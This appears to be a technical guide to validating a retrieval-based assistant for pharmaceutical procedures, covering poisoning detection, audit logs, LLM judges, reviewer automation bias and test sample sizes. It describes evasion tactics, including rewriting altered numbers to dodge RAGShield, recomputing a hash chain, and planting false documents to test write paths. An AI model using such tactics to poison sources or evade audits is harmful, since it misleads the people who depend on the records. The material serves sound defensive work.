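RAGShield instead compares the figures themselves. For each number, it extracts what the number describes, any qualifier, the value and the unit, for example "hold time, intermediate, 48, hours". It then looks up the same claim in other sources and computes

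κ = sources that give the same value / all other sources that state the claim

The system marks the claim as suspicious if κ is 0 or if the only other source stating the claim gives a different value.

Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority (IRS). RAGShield caught all 430 altered figures, while a check based on embeddings missed 82%. The test favoured RAGShield because Patil altered only claims that appeared in at least two passages. A hold-time limit that appears in only one procedure has no second source, so the system would leave it unverified.

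An attacker can also avoid detection by writing the number differently. In a separate test, the software missed 43 of 139 altered claims because it did not recognise forms such as "$15.5K" or spelled-out numbers. It might also miss a procedure that gives the limit as "three days". Patil argues that unusual forms make it harder for a language model to use the false value, which is plausible for "103.3% of the prior year amount" but not for "three days".

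### When only the newest document is right

Suppose the plant ran this comparison on 1 April, when revision 7 took effect. Revision 6 and two documents that repeat its limit, a training slide and a validation summary, all give 72 hours, so κ is 0/3 and the software marks the new limit as suspicious. Patil's system also replaces the suspicious passage with one that has the majority value. The defence would therefore remove the correct limit, and the supervisor would get 72 hours for Batch A.

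RAGShield also has a calendar of expected changes. US tax figures, for example, normally change on 1 January after an announcement in the autumn, so a change in May would raise an alarm. Plants revise procedures whenever they need to, so a calendar would produce many false alarms there. A change on the expected date could still contain a wrong number.

Patil's test for false alarms does not show how often this would happen, because it used 100 encyclopedia passages with no government figures, which left the software nothing to compare. A useful test would include genuine updates that contradict every older source.

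A plant can still extract figures but compare them with the approved change request instead of with a majority. Before anyone signs revision 7, software lists every number that differs from revision 6, and a reviewer compares the list with the request to reduce 72 hours to 48. If the draft has 84, the reviewer will see a change that nobody requested.

The reviewer also has to check that every requested change is present in the draft. If the insider puts 72 back into the draft, section 6.3 matches revision 6 and does not appear on the list, so the reviewer can catch the reversal only this way. The method also fails if the same person can alter both the request and the draft, so different people should control them.

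Once revision 7 is in force, the plant can use the comparison to find outdated copies. The software checks each copy against the approved revision and flags the training slide that still gives 72 hours.

### What the audit record has to hold

Suppose a supervisor cleared Batch A on 15 April after reading the assistant's answer, and an inspector asks about it a year later. Asking the assistant again may not reproduce what the supervisor saw. In *ContextNest*, researchers repeated 50 queries on 1,060 documents, and an embedding search with realistic settings returned varying sets of documents for 80% of the queries. On average, 61% of the documents that appeared in either of two sets appeared in both. The plant therefore has to record the original answer and its sources when the assistant gives the answer.

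In the September 2026 interview by Köllisch and O'Connell, Köllisch gives a good basic list: the user's identity, the time, the question, the user's access rights, the system configuration, the identifiers and versions of the retrieved sources, the response, and relevant later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the prompt template, the similarity scores, the access filter and the version of the embedding model. For the hold-time question, the plant also needs the date it asked about and the state of the register:

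| Record | Example for Batch A | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| User, access rights and time | Shift supervisor, 15 April 2026, 09:12 | Who relied on the answer, and which documents that person could see |
| Question and date in question | "Was 60 hours within the limit?", 10 April 2026 | Whether the software used the date of the hold |
| Site, product and filter settings | Site and product from the batch record | Why the software excluded other documents |
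| Register and manifest versions | The versions in use at 09:12 | Which revisions the system treated as in force |
| Retrieved passages | Document, revision, section, score, hash and exact text | What the model received |
| Prompt template, model and embedding model | Version and settings of each | Whether a later software change affected the result |
| Answer and citations | The full text on the screen | Whether the answer matched its sources |
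| Later actions | Source opened, no deviation recorded | How the answer affected the decision |

Köllisch keeps the source content in the controlled knowledge base and records only its identifiers and versions. This avoids another set of copies, but it can fail when the record matters most. If someone had changed 48 to 72 in the index, the identifier would lead the inspector to the genuine revision 7, which gives 48 hours and would not explain the assistant's answer. A passage hash would reveal that the text was different, but the inspector would need the text itself to see the 72. For quality decisions, the plant should store the few passages in each prompt in a log that the assistant cannot search.

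The record should also distinguish the passages the software retrieved from those the answer relied on. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) treats a decision as properly supported only if everything cited as its authority was effective and applicable. A supervisor could reach the right conclusion about Batch A from a draft that happens to give 48 hours, and the record would have to show that the conclusion came from a draft. Salas also warns that if a model accepts the wrong policy, the log can faithfully preserve that mistake.

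*AuditWeave* (2026) describes the reviewer's task as starting from one conclusion and following the evidence for it in order. An auditor can check that this is possible by choosing a closed deviation and asking the plant to trace it back to the signed file. After an incident, the plant can search the same record for other decisions that used the passage.

The log itself needs protection from changes. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

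hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits the entry for 15 April, its hash and every later hash change. But an administrator who controls the whole log can edit the entry and recompute the rest of the chain. *Hearsay* (2026), which examines the records AI agents keep, therefore does not class a chain as tamper-evident if the system signs only its own record. An outsider must be able to check the log against something the system did not write. The plant could send the latest hash to the quality unit every night and store it where the assistant's administrators have no write access.

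## Checking an answer before a decision rests on it

The log lets an inspector see, a year later, what the assistant answered about Batch A, but by then the plant may have released the batch. The plant therefore has to check the answer before anyone acts on it. Many systems already check whether an answer matches its source. The wrong answer about Batch A would pass that check, so the plant also has to check whether the source applied on 10 April.

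### A faithful answer from revision 6

A groundedness check asks whether the retrieved passages support the answer. Software, usually a second language model, splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with the passages. A common score is

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the assistant answers, "The limit is 72 hours. Section 6.3 of revision 6 sets it." The retrieved passage supports both claims, so the score is 2/2. If it had answered 48 hours from the same passage, the score would have been lower, even though 48 hours was the right limit.

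Checks on the form of an answer have a similar limit. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) point out that software can confirm that a model has returned a permitted deviation class, such as minor or major, but not that the class is right.

A groundedness check is still worth running because it can catch invented text, such as a clause that permits 60 hours with a supervisor's signature. But the plant has to test how many good answers the check blocks, because the answer check in Yingyan He's tests blocked many.

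The check is somewhat more useful if the answer must include the date it applies to and the passage is labelled with the last date it was in force. The answer "On 10 April 2026 the limit was 72 hours" then conflicts with the label "in force to 31 March 2026", although comparing the two dates does not require a language model.

### Looking up every cited revision

The cheapest check on whether a source applied is a short program that reads the document register:

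1. Find the document number and revision in every citation. If the answer has no citation, block it.
2. Read the entry for that revision, including its sites and products.
3. Compare its period in force with the date in question.
4. Block the answer if any cited revision has no entry or did not apply.

For Batch A, the lookup blocks an answer that cites revision 6. For Batch B, it lets the same citation through.

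The register lookup is useful even in a system that already filters passages by date, because the filter checks only what goes into the prompt and the lookup checks the answer itself. The lookup can catch an answer cached in March, a revision number that the model copied from a reference list, or a mistake in the filter's settings. It should read the register directly, not the labels copied onto passages. The plant can run it again when the investigator signs the decision, in case someone has corrected the register since the first check.

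The lookup does not check the content of the answer. If the assistant cites revision 7 but gives the limit as 72 hours, the lookup passes the answer and only the groundedness check can catch the error, so the plant needs both.

Errors in the register also lead to errors in the check. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested a lookup in a correct record of 48 replacements among internet standards. It caught all 48 outdated citations without a false alarm. After they deleted half of the replacements from the record, it caught the 24 citations whose replacements were still listed and none of the others. In a separate case study on Indian solar regulations, they had AI extract the record from the documents, and human checkers found that 5 of 34 sampled links described no change. A register maintained by document control should be more accurate, but someone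 can still forget to enter the change notice of 15 June.

### A language model as judge

A language model can read the documents, so it might notice that one has replaced another even if nobody recorded the change. Shah and colleagues tested four LLM judges (language models that review answers) on RFCs, the numbered documents that define many internet standards. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, so the researchers did not have to label the right answers themselves.

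They drew 48 replacements from the index. Each question asked which document specified a subject on a given date, and the judge had to review an answer that cited one document. For every wrong answer there were three matched correct ones:

| Item | The answer cites | Correct? | Similar case in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A replaced document, after its replacement | No | Revision 6 for Batch A |
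| Control | The replacing document, on the same date | Yes | Revision 7 for Batch A |
| Date control | The replaced document, before its replacement existed | Yes | Revision 6 for a hold in 2025 |
| Decoy | An older document that a newer one updates but does not replace | Yes | Revision 7 after a notice that adds a form to it |

A judge that rejects every old document will catch the faults but also wrongly reject the date controls, and one that rejects any document with a newer neighbour will wrongly reject the decoys.

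Shah and colleagues gave the judge the title, date and abstract of both the older and the newer document. They removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement, so the judge normally had to infer it. In some runs they added the cited document's line from the record of replacements. They then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements at random, so the record listed those 24 replaced documents as "in force". A judge got credit for finding a fault only if it gave replacement as the reason.

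With the correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, about as many as the simple lookup. A supplier who demonstrates a judge with a complete record has therefore shown very little about the judge. The useful results are for the 24 faults whose replacement was missing from the record:

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Same line, as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
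|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer faults when they were shown the record, even though they still had both documents. When they missed a fault, they usually reported no finding. This was true of every miss by Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Gemma in the "in force" condition, and of 13 of Claude's 15.

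The false statement in the record does not fully explain the drop, because changing it to "No replacement recorded", which was true, restored few of the lost catches. Presenting the line as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most or all of them for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, because it had lost only eight catches. Gemma recovered few with either change.

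The false alarms came back too. These are the numbers of decoys, out of 48, that each judge wrongly flagged:

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Unverified note | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was correct about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts would have had no reason to flag more decoys after a warning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly went back to relying on the texts. Some of these flags are defensible, because a few of the newer documents define a new version of a protocol, which a reader might well prefer to cite.

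The drop also appeared when the researchers deleted a different random half of the record. Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0. Half of the missing replacements were the same in both draws, so the second draw checks whether the drop depended on which half was deleted, but it is not a fully independent repeat.

The models may not have reported conflicts between the record and the texts because the reply form had no option for doing so. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, while GPT-5.5 used it for 2, Gemma for 3 and Claude for none. A plant can easily add this option, but it may help with only some models.

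### Which replacements a judge notices

The judges relied partly on how similar two documents looked. In 33 of the 48 replacements, the titles were nearly identical, and each judge caught 29 to 33 of these from the texts alone. Of the 15 with different titles, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. Every decoy they flagged also had nearly the same title as its newer neighbour.

Two revisions of a hold-time procedure look very much alike, which should help a judge. The notice of 15 June looks nothing like revision 7, and someone is more likely to leave it out of the register. But the notice states that section 6.3 does not apply for now. Shah and colleagues removed such statements, except in a pilot on 24 of the replacements, where they left the newer document's own notice of replacement in the prompt. In that pilot, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught every fault and objected to none of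 the date controls. The plant should therefore give the judge the full wording of any notice.

Testing a judge only on wrong answers can be badly misleading. In the pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults from the two texts, about as many as the best judges. It also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was mostly reacting to the age of the documents. In the plant, it would probably reject the correct answer about Batch B. Two worked examples in the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5.

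Counting every objection would skew the results the other way. Given only the texts, Claude objected to 19 of the 48 controls, but none of its objections was that the document was out of date.

The study covers one collection, uses abstracts instead of full documents, and tests only whole replacements, not partial amendments. Newer models than these four are in use. Each judge's drop is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the judges is not reliable, because Claude lost only 1 of 11 catches in the pilot, which used different deletions. Shah and colleagues have released their test, which takes about 1,200 model calls per judge, so a company can run it on its own model and register.

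### Running the lookup and the judge separately

A reasonable inference is that a plant should run the lookup and the judge separately, and should not show the judge a register that may have gaps as if it were authoritative. Shah and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but their counts allow an estimate. The lookup in the damaged record catches 24 faults, and the judge working from the texts alone can add those it catches among the other 24:

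| Judge | Faults caught by a judge that sees the damaged record | Faults caught by the lookup and judge separately | Decoys flagged with the record | Decoys flagged separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 47 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 41 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 | 37 | 0 | 6 |

The separate checks catch many more faults but raise a few more false alarms. Half of the record was missing in this test, so a plant with a nearly complete register would gain much less and might notice the false alarms more than the faults caught. It can limit the disruption from false alarms by blocking an answer when the lookup fails, but sending it to document control when only the judge objects. Someone there then compares the register with the signed documents.

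The judge also needs both the older and the newer document to compare, as it had throughout the test. If the plant gives it only the passages that passed the date filter, a wrong register entry may leave it with revision 6 alone. In the pilot, Gemini gave the right reason for only 11 of 24 faults when it received the citation without either text. The plant could run a separate search for the judge across all revisions and notices, without the date filter. Those texts should carry the effective dates from the signed cover pages, since approval dates alone could lead the judge to a wrong answer about Batch B.

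### How often people catch wrong advice

Human review is the most expensive check, and it isn't dependable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that experiments often merge: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they still rely on it. A check can also fail to find the error. For example, a supervisor might doubt the 72-hour limit, open the citation, read "72 hours" in revision 6 and trust the answer more than before.

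Much of the best evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint from August 2025, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other group's contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training and the freedom to ignore the advice evidently did not stop the errors from affecting the physicians' reasoning.

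The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists that found a much larger effect. They rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Users may come to trust an assistant in the same way if it finds the right procedure for months before its first wrong answer.

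AI explanations do not reliably help. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to different kinds of AI explanation. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Sources have been better than explanations at helping people recognize wrong answers. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. When the system provided sources, people relied less on the wrong ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for claims about data. People rated incorrect claims as less accurate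 when citations opened the steps of the analysis than when they saw program code or no explanation. They rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation.

These results are less encouraging for a superseded document, because a faithful answer from revision 6 gives the reader no mismatch to find.

### What the reviewer should see

A general warning is the easiest safeguard to display but probably the least useful. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Telling users where a system tends to fail worked better, although there is less evidence for it. This supports the earlier suggestion to print the end date of revision 6 beside the answer.

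None of the experiments described here tested showing a document's revision and status beside a citation. The closest tested case-specific warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

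The trial supports putting a specific signal beside the answer, but it does not show which part of the display helped. For a private hold time, a status from the register is better evidence than ratings from other models. The status should read "in force on 10 April 2026" or "not in force on 10 April 2026", because the meaning of a green light alone is unclear.

The plant can also show the old and new values of a changed clause, for example "Section 6.3: 72 hours until 31 March 2026, 48 hours from 1 April 2026". These experiments did not test this either, but Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Showing both values gives the reviewer an inconsistency to notice. The software can copy both clauses directly from the approved revisions and print them beside the answer, without passing the old value through the answering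 model.

Researchers have had mixed results from asking reviewers to enter their own judgement before seeing an AI's answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders. Among physicians given written explanations from a language model, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Each of the eight groups had about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

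Wrong suggestions barely affected the physicians' accuracy in that study. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* attributes this to their experience, but they had diagnosed only 11.5% of cases correctly without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen by much.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians who saw an AI's opinion before answering with clinicians who saw it afterward, 70 in total. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the AI alone scored close to 90%, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial does not show which order is better when the AI's advice is wrong.

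Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answer could influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. If the plant asks an investigator to classify a deviation first, the software should keep that classification out of the model's prompt. Otherwise, the model's second opinion may partly repeat the investigator's.

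For deviation classification, it is still sensible for investigators to enter a class before seeing the advice. This takes little time and records their initial judgment. Over many cases, the quality unit can count how often people changed a right classification to a wrong one, which is a better measure than asking whether they like the tool. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people were more satisfied with a language model's search results even when their decisions were less accurate.

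### The hold-time answer under each check

The assistant's answer, "72 hours" with a citation to revision 6, is wrong for Batch A and right for Batch B. The middle column covers the register error described earlier, which extended revision 6 to 30 April. The results for the judge and the reviewer are inferences from the experiments, not measurements.

| Check | Batch A, correct register | Batch A, wrong dates in the register | Batch B |
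|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Register lookup | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Judge with both signed revisions and no register line | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| Judge with a register line presented as authoritative | Probably fails | May well pass | Probably passes |
| Reviewer who opens only the citation | Probably passes, unless the reviewer remembers the new limit | Same | Passes, unless the reviewer applies the new limit |
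| Reviewer who sees both signed clauses with their dates | Should fail | Should fail | Should pass |

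## Testing the system and responding to a wrong source

Before anyone relies on the assistant, a plant can measure how often its filters, checks and reviewers stop a 72-hour answer for Batch A. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 describes how to organise such a test for models in critical work, and companies may apply the same principles to language models in non-critical work. The plant first approves a written plan, which an expert in the process helps to write. The plan covers the intended use, the measures, the pass marks and every step of the test.

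Under the draft, a company may not set the pass mark below what the existing process already achieves without the model. Bhandari notes in Pharmaceutical Online that a company therefore needs to measure how well people do the job today. The plant can do this by giving supervisors the same questions and only the document management system, then counting how often they use the wrong revision.

### Questions from clauses that changed

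A question about an unchanged clause gets the same answer from either revision, so it can't show whether the assistant used the right one. The best source of questions is a list of the values that differ between successive revisions of each procedure, which ordinary comparison software can produce. For the hold-time procedure, the questions might look like this:

| Type of question | Example | Correct result |
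|---|---|---|
| Changed clause | Limit for a hold on 10 April 2026 | 48 hours, revision 7 |
| Past date | Limit for a hold on 20 March 2026, asked in May | 72 hours, revision 6 |
| Approved but not yet effective | Limit today, with the test system's clock set to 20 March | 72 hours, revision 6 |
| Withdrawn document | A step from a procedure that ended without a replacement | No applicable document |
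| Later change notice | Limit for a hold on 20 June 2026 | Section 6.3 suspended, with the notice |
| False premise | "The limit is 72 hours, so was Batch A all right?" | 48 hours, so the hold was a deviation |
| Unchanged clause | Any value that is the same in both revisions | That value, and not a refusal |

Two people should each use the signed documents to work out the correct results independently. If they used the register, a wrong date in it would produce the same mistake in the expected results and in the assistant's answers, and the test would pass. PIC/S similarly suggests independent verification by several experts, and its draft advises against using generative AI to produce test data or correct answers without full justification. The developers should not see the test questions, because they could adjust the search settings until those questions passed.

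### False documents in a separate copy

Questions about genuine revisions do not test whether someone can insert a false document. That test requires a separate copy of the system with the same permissions as the real one. AppSec Labs' *Retrieval, Context and Data Poisoning*, a security-testing firm's catalogue of tests, recommends listing every indexed source and who can write to it. With the operator's agreement, the tester then inserts a false document and queries the system from a different user's account. The plant must be able to rebuild the index afterwards.

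Each false document should contain a limit that appears nowhere else, so that the number in an answer identifies the write path:

| Write path | False limit | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Memo on a shared drive | 61 hours | The memo never enters the index |
| Unapproved draft in the document system | 62 hours | The draft never enters the index |
| Supplier manual | 63 hours | The software holds it until a named person confirms it |
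| Approved file, edited before ingestion | 64 hours | The file's hash fails and ingestion stops |
| Passage edited in the index | 65 hours | The passage's hash fails and the software withholds it |

The odd number is a better marker than the words "test document", which might lead the model to ignore the text. The tester should also keep a list of the planted files and their hashes to confirm later that they have been removed. AppSec Labs also recommends checking whether the software accepts the labels that arrive with a document without verifying them. The tester can give the false memo a valid-looking document number and an effective date of 1 April, and see whether it passes the date filter.

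If the 61-hour memo gets into an answer even once, the plant has to block the route it took, however many other attempts to get it in failed. These tests are not a sample for estimating how often this happens.

### Scoring retrieval, answer and decision

A correct final answer can hide a fault earlier in the system. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in clinical drug development, therefore recommend testing the steps that lead to an output as well as the output. For the plant, this means recording which passages the search returned, what the assistant answered and what the person decided. In the case of Batch A, the combination shows where to look:

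| Retrieved | Answer | Decision | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 6 | 72 hours | No deviation | Index, register or filter, and the review missed it |
| Revision 6 | 72 hours | Deviation | Index, register or filter, but the reviewer caught it |
| Revision 7 | 72 hours | No deviation | Language model or a cached answer, and the review missed it |
| Revision 7 | 48 hours | No deviation | The reviewer, or what the screen showed |
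| Nothing | No answer | Referred to document control | A missing revision or an overly strict filter |

To score supervisors' decisions, the plant has to give them realistic cases in a training system, some with a deliberately wrong answer. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that a reviewer can reject an implausible recommendation and still miss a retrieval error that the screen does not show. The test should therefore use the screen supervisors normally use and the usual time pressure.

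Refusals should be scored separately from wrong answers. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), describes SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinical questions from national guidelines. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while GPT-4o without retrieval produced 6 in 80. But in 35 tests (10.5%), SmartGuideline wrongly said it could not answer. In a plant, a refusal is safer than a wrong limit, but if one question in ten fails, supervisors will start keeping their own copies of procedures.

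### Why 299

Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of questions, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of 299 passes is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. A plant that sees 299 passes can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, because an assistant that bad would pass the test less than one time in twenty. To find the upper limit for any n, set the chance to 5% and solve for p:

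p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p this is close to 3/n. Manufacturers already use the same calculation to validate physical processes. Pharmaceutical Online (2016) points out that 298 parts without a failure are not enough for 95% confidence in 99% reliability (0.99²⁹⁸ is just over 5%).

| Independent tests, all passed | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 29 | 10% or more |
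| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |

Quality Magazine suggests 29 samples for low-risk medical devices, 59 for medium-risk ones and 299 for high-risk ones. The hold-time lookup belongs in the high-risk group because its errors can leave no trace. The scoring formula in VITAL would probably put it much lower. Burugupalli and colleagues start with a score from 1 to 10 for how independently the software acts, then multiply it by factors for reversibility, transparency and effects on patients. A tool that summarises documents starts at 2. The lookup's errors are hard to reverse, its sources are visible and its effect on patients is indirect, so it scores 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 3.75, which counts as low risk. A plant should not use this score to justify a smaller test, because Burugupalli and colleagues describe the multipliers as illustrative and have not yet done their planned evaluation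 of the framework.

To rule out a 1% failure rate with one failure allowed, the plant needs 473 tests, and it has to decide to allow that failure before testing starts. Fixing the fault and rerunning the same question does not restore the original result, because the developers now know the question.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that the usual error bar for a percentage shrinks to zero when every answer is right, which wrongly suggests certainty. For small tests, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula that still gives reasonable results near 0% and 100%. For SmartGuideline's 35 refusals in 333 tests, the Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 14%, assuming that the tests were independent.

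### Ten questions on one procedure

The formula fails if the plant reaches 299 by asking ten questions about each of 30 procedures. All ten questions on the hold-time procedure depend on the same register entry, file and release message, so they will probably all pass if revision 7 reached the index and may all fail if it didn't.

Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a group of perfectly correlated questions counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each text, the correct standard error, which accounts for these groups, was 3.05 times the one that ignored them. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of independent questions, the test was as informative as one with about a ninth as many questions, all independent.

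Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, also cites:

D = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of questions per procedure and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. Dividing the number of questions by D gives the approximate number of independent ones. For 300 questions on 30 procedures, all passed:

| Correlation ρ | Independent questions | Failure rate ruled out |
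|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | About 1% or more |
| 0.1 | 158 | About 2% or more |
| 0.5 | 55 | About 5% or more |
| 1 | 30 | About 10% or more |

The plant cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because identical scores contain no information about correlation. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles groups by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random from the results. This is useful when some questions fail, but if they all pass, every draw also passes and the error bar is zero again. The safest course is to count procedures, scoring one question from each of 299.

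A smaller plant may have only 120 procedures with changed clauses. If it tests one clause in each and the assistant passes every test, the plant can rule out a failure rate of about 2.5% or more. The plant still needs this estimate after testing every such procedure, because people will ask other questions and next month's revisions are not in the set. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions, which the plant has measured here, from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

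Tests run on the same afternoon also use the same version of the index. If the index updates on Sundays, 299 questions asked on a Monday may all pass, but by Saturday the same questions would fail for every procedure revised that week. The plant should spread the test over several index updates and include days when new revisions take effect.

Repeating a question does not add an independent trial either, but it measures consistency. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent the same 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments five times on each of two days. Each request asked whether a device's documents met a requirement. Twelve deployments changed their verdict on at least one request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent verdicts within a day but changed one or two between days, so a one-day test would have missed the variation.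 Five identical answers rule out only change rates above 45%, by the same formula with n = 5.

### An estimate of wrong decisions a month

A failure rate means little until the plant knows how many decisions it affects. All the inputs in this estimate are invented, and a plant would replace them with its own measurements:

- Staff ask 2,000 questions a month.
- 5% of them concern recently changed clauses, which makes 100.
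- For 10% of those, the search returns only the old revision, which makes 10.
- The assistant follows the old revision in 95% of those cases, which makes 9.5.
- Reviewers miss 40% of the wrong answers, which leaves 3.8 wrong decisions.

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 3.8

Halving any of these inputs halves the result, so the most effective control is the one that can reduce its input the furthest. The improvements below are invented too:

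| Control | Change in the input | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.8 |
| A model that declines more often | 95% to 80% | 3.2 |
| Revision status and both limits on the screen | 40% to 20% | 1.9 |
| Hard date filter | 10% to 0.5% | 0.19 |
| Date filter and better screen | Both | 0.095 |

To match the filter, reviewers would have to miss only 2% of wrong answers, which seems very unlikely given the experiments on automation bias. A better model would help little when revision 6 is the only text in its prompt. The remaining 0.5% mainly represents mistakes in the register, so after installing the filter the plant would gain most from a second person checking each entry.

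The estimate probably overstates the harm in one respect, because a wrong limit changes the finding only if the hold lasted more than 48 but no more than 72 hours. A 40-hour hold is acceptable under both revisions, and an 80-hour hold is a deviation under both. The average also hides bursts, because one failed update can cause a month's worth of errors in a few days.

Without controls, the assistant in this example gives wrong answers to 9.5% of questions on changed clauses. It would still have a 37% chance of passing ten independent tests on such questions, and 29 passes would not quite be enough to rule out that error rate. If it passed 299 of these tests, the plant could expect at most about one wrong answer among the 100 such questions asked each month, and reviewers would miss at most about 0.4 wrong answers a month.

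### When to test again

Under PIC/S's draft, a company has to assess any change to the model, the system or the process, and fully justify a decision not to retest. Köllisch, in the interview by Köllisch and O'Connell, lists changes to the model, the ingestion or embedding steps and other preprocessing as reasons for a new approved version. Burugupalli and colleagues add prompts, data sources, access permissions and intended use. The plant does not need to repeat the whole test each time:

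| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New batch of revisions | Questions on the clauses that changed, plus some on other procedures |
| Embedding model or search settings | All retrieval tests, then answers wherever the passages differ |
| Language model or prompt | All answer tests, and decision tests if the wording on the screen changes |
| Ingestion code or text extraction | A comparison of the passages with the approved pages, then all retrieval tests and the false documents |
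| Permissions or a new source | The false documents, through every write path |
| New site, product or use | New questions for that group, at full sample size |

Suzuki shows how to limit a retest to what a system change has affected. His system, built to give identical output every time, stores a hash of each stage's result, from extracted text to final answer. When he moved it to a different type of graphics processor, he found by comparing the hashes that ordinary text was unchanged but that text read from scanned pages differed in 10 of 43 documents. Verdicts changed for 34 of 776 assessments. A plant could use a list of such changes to decide which tests to repeat and which past answers to review.

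This works only for stages that give the same output for the same input. In Suzuki's tests, just rebuilding a standard Elasticsearch index from identical data changed the results for 3 of 33 queries. Similarly, a customer can detect a supplier's unannounced change to a hosted model only through statistical tests.

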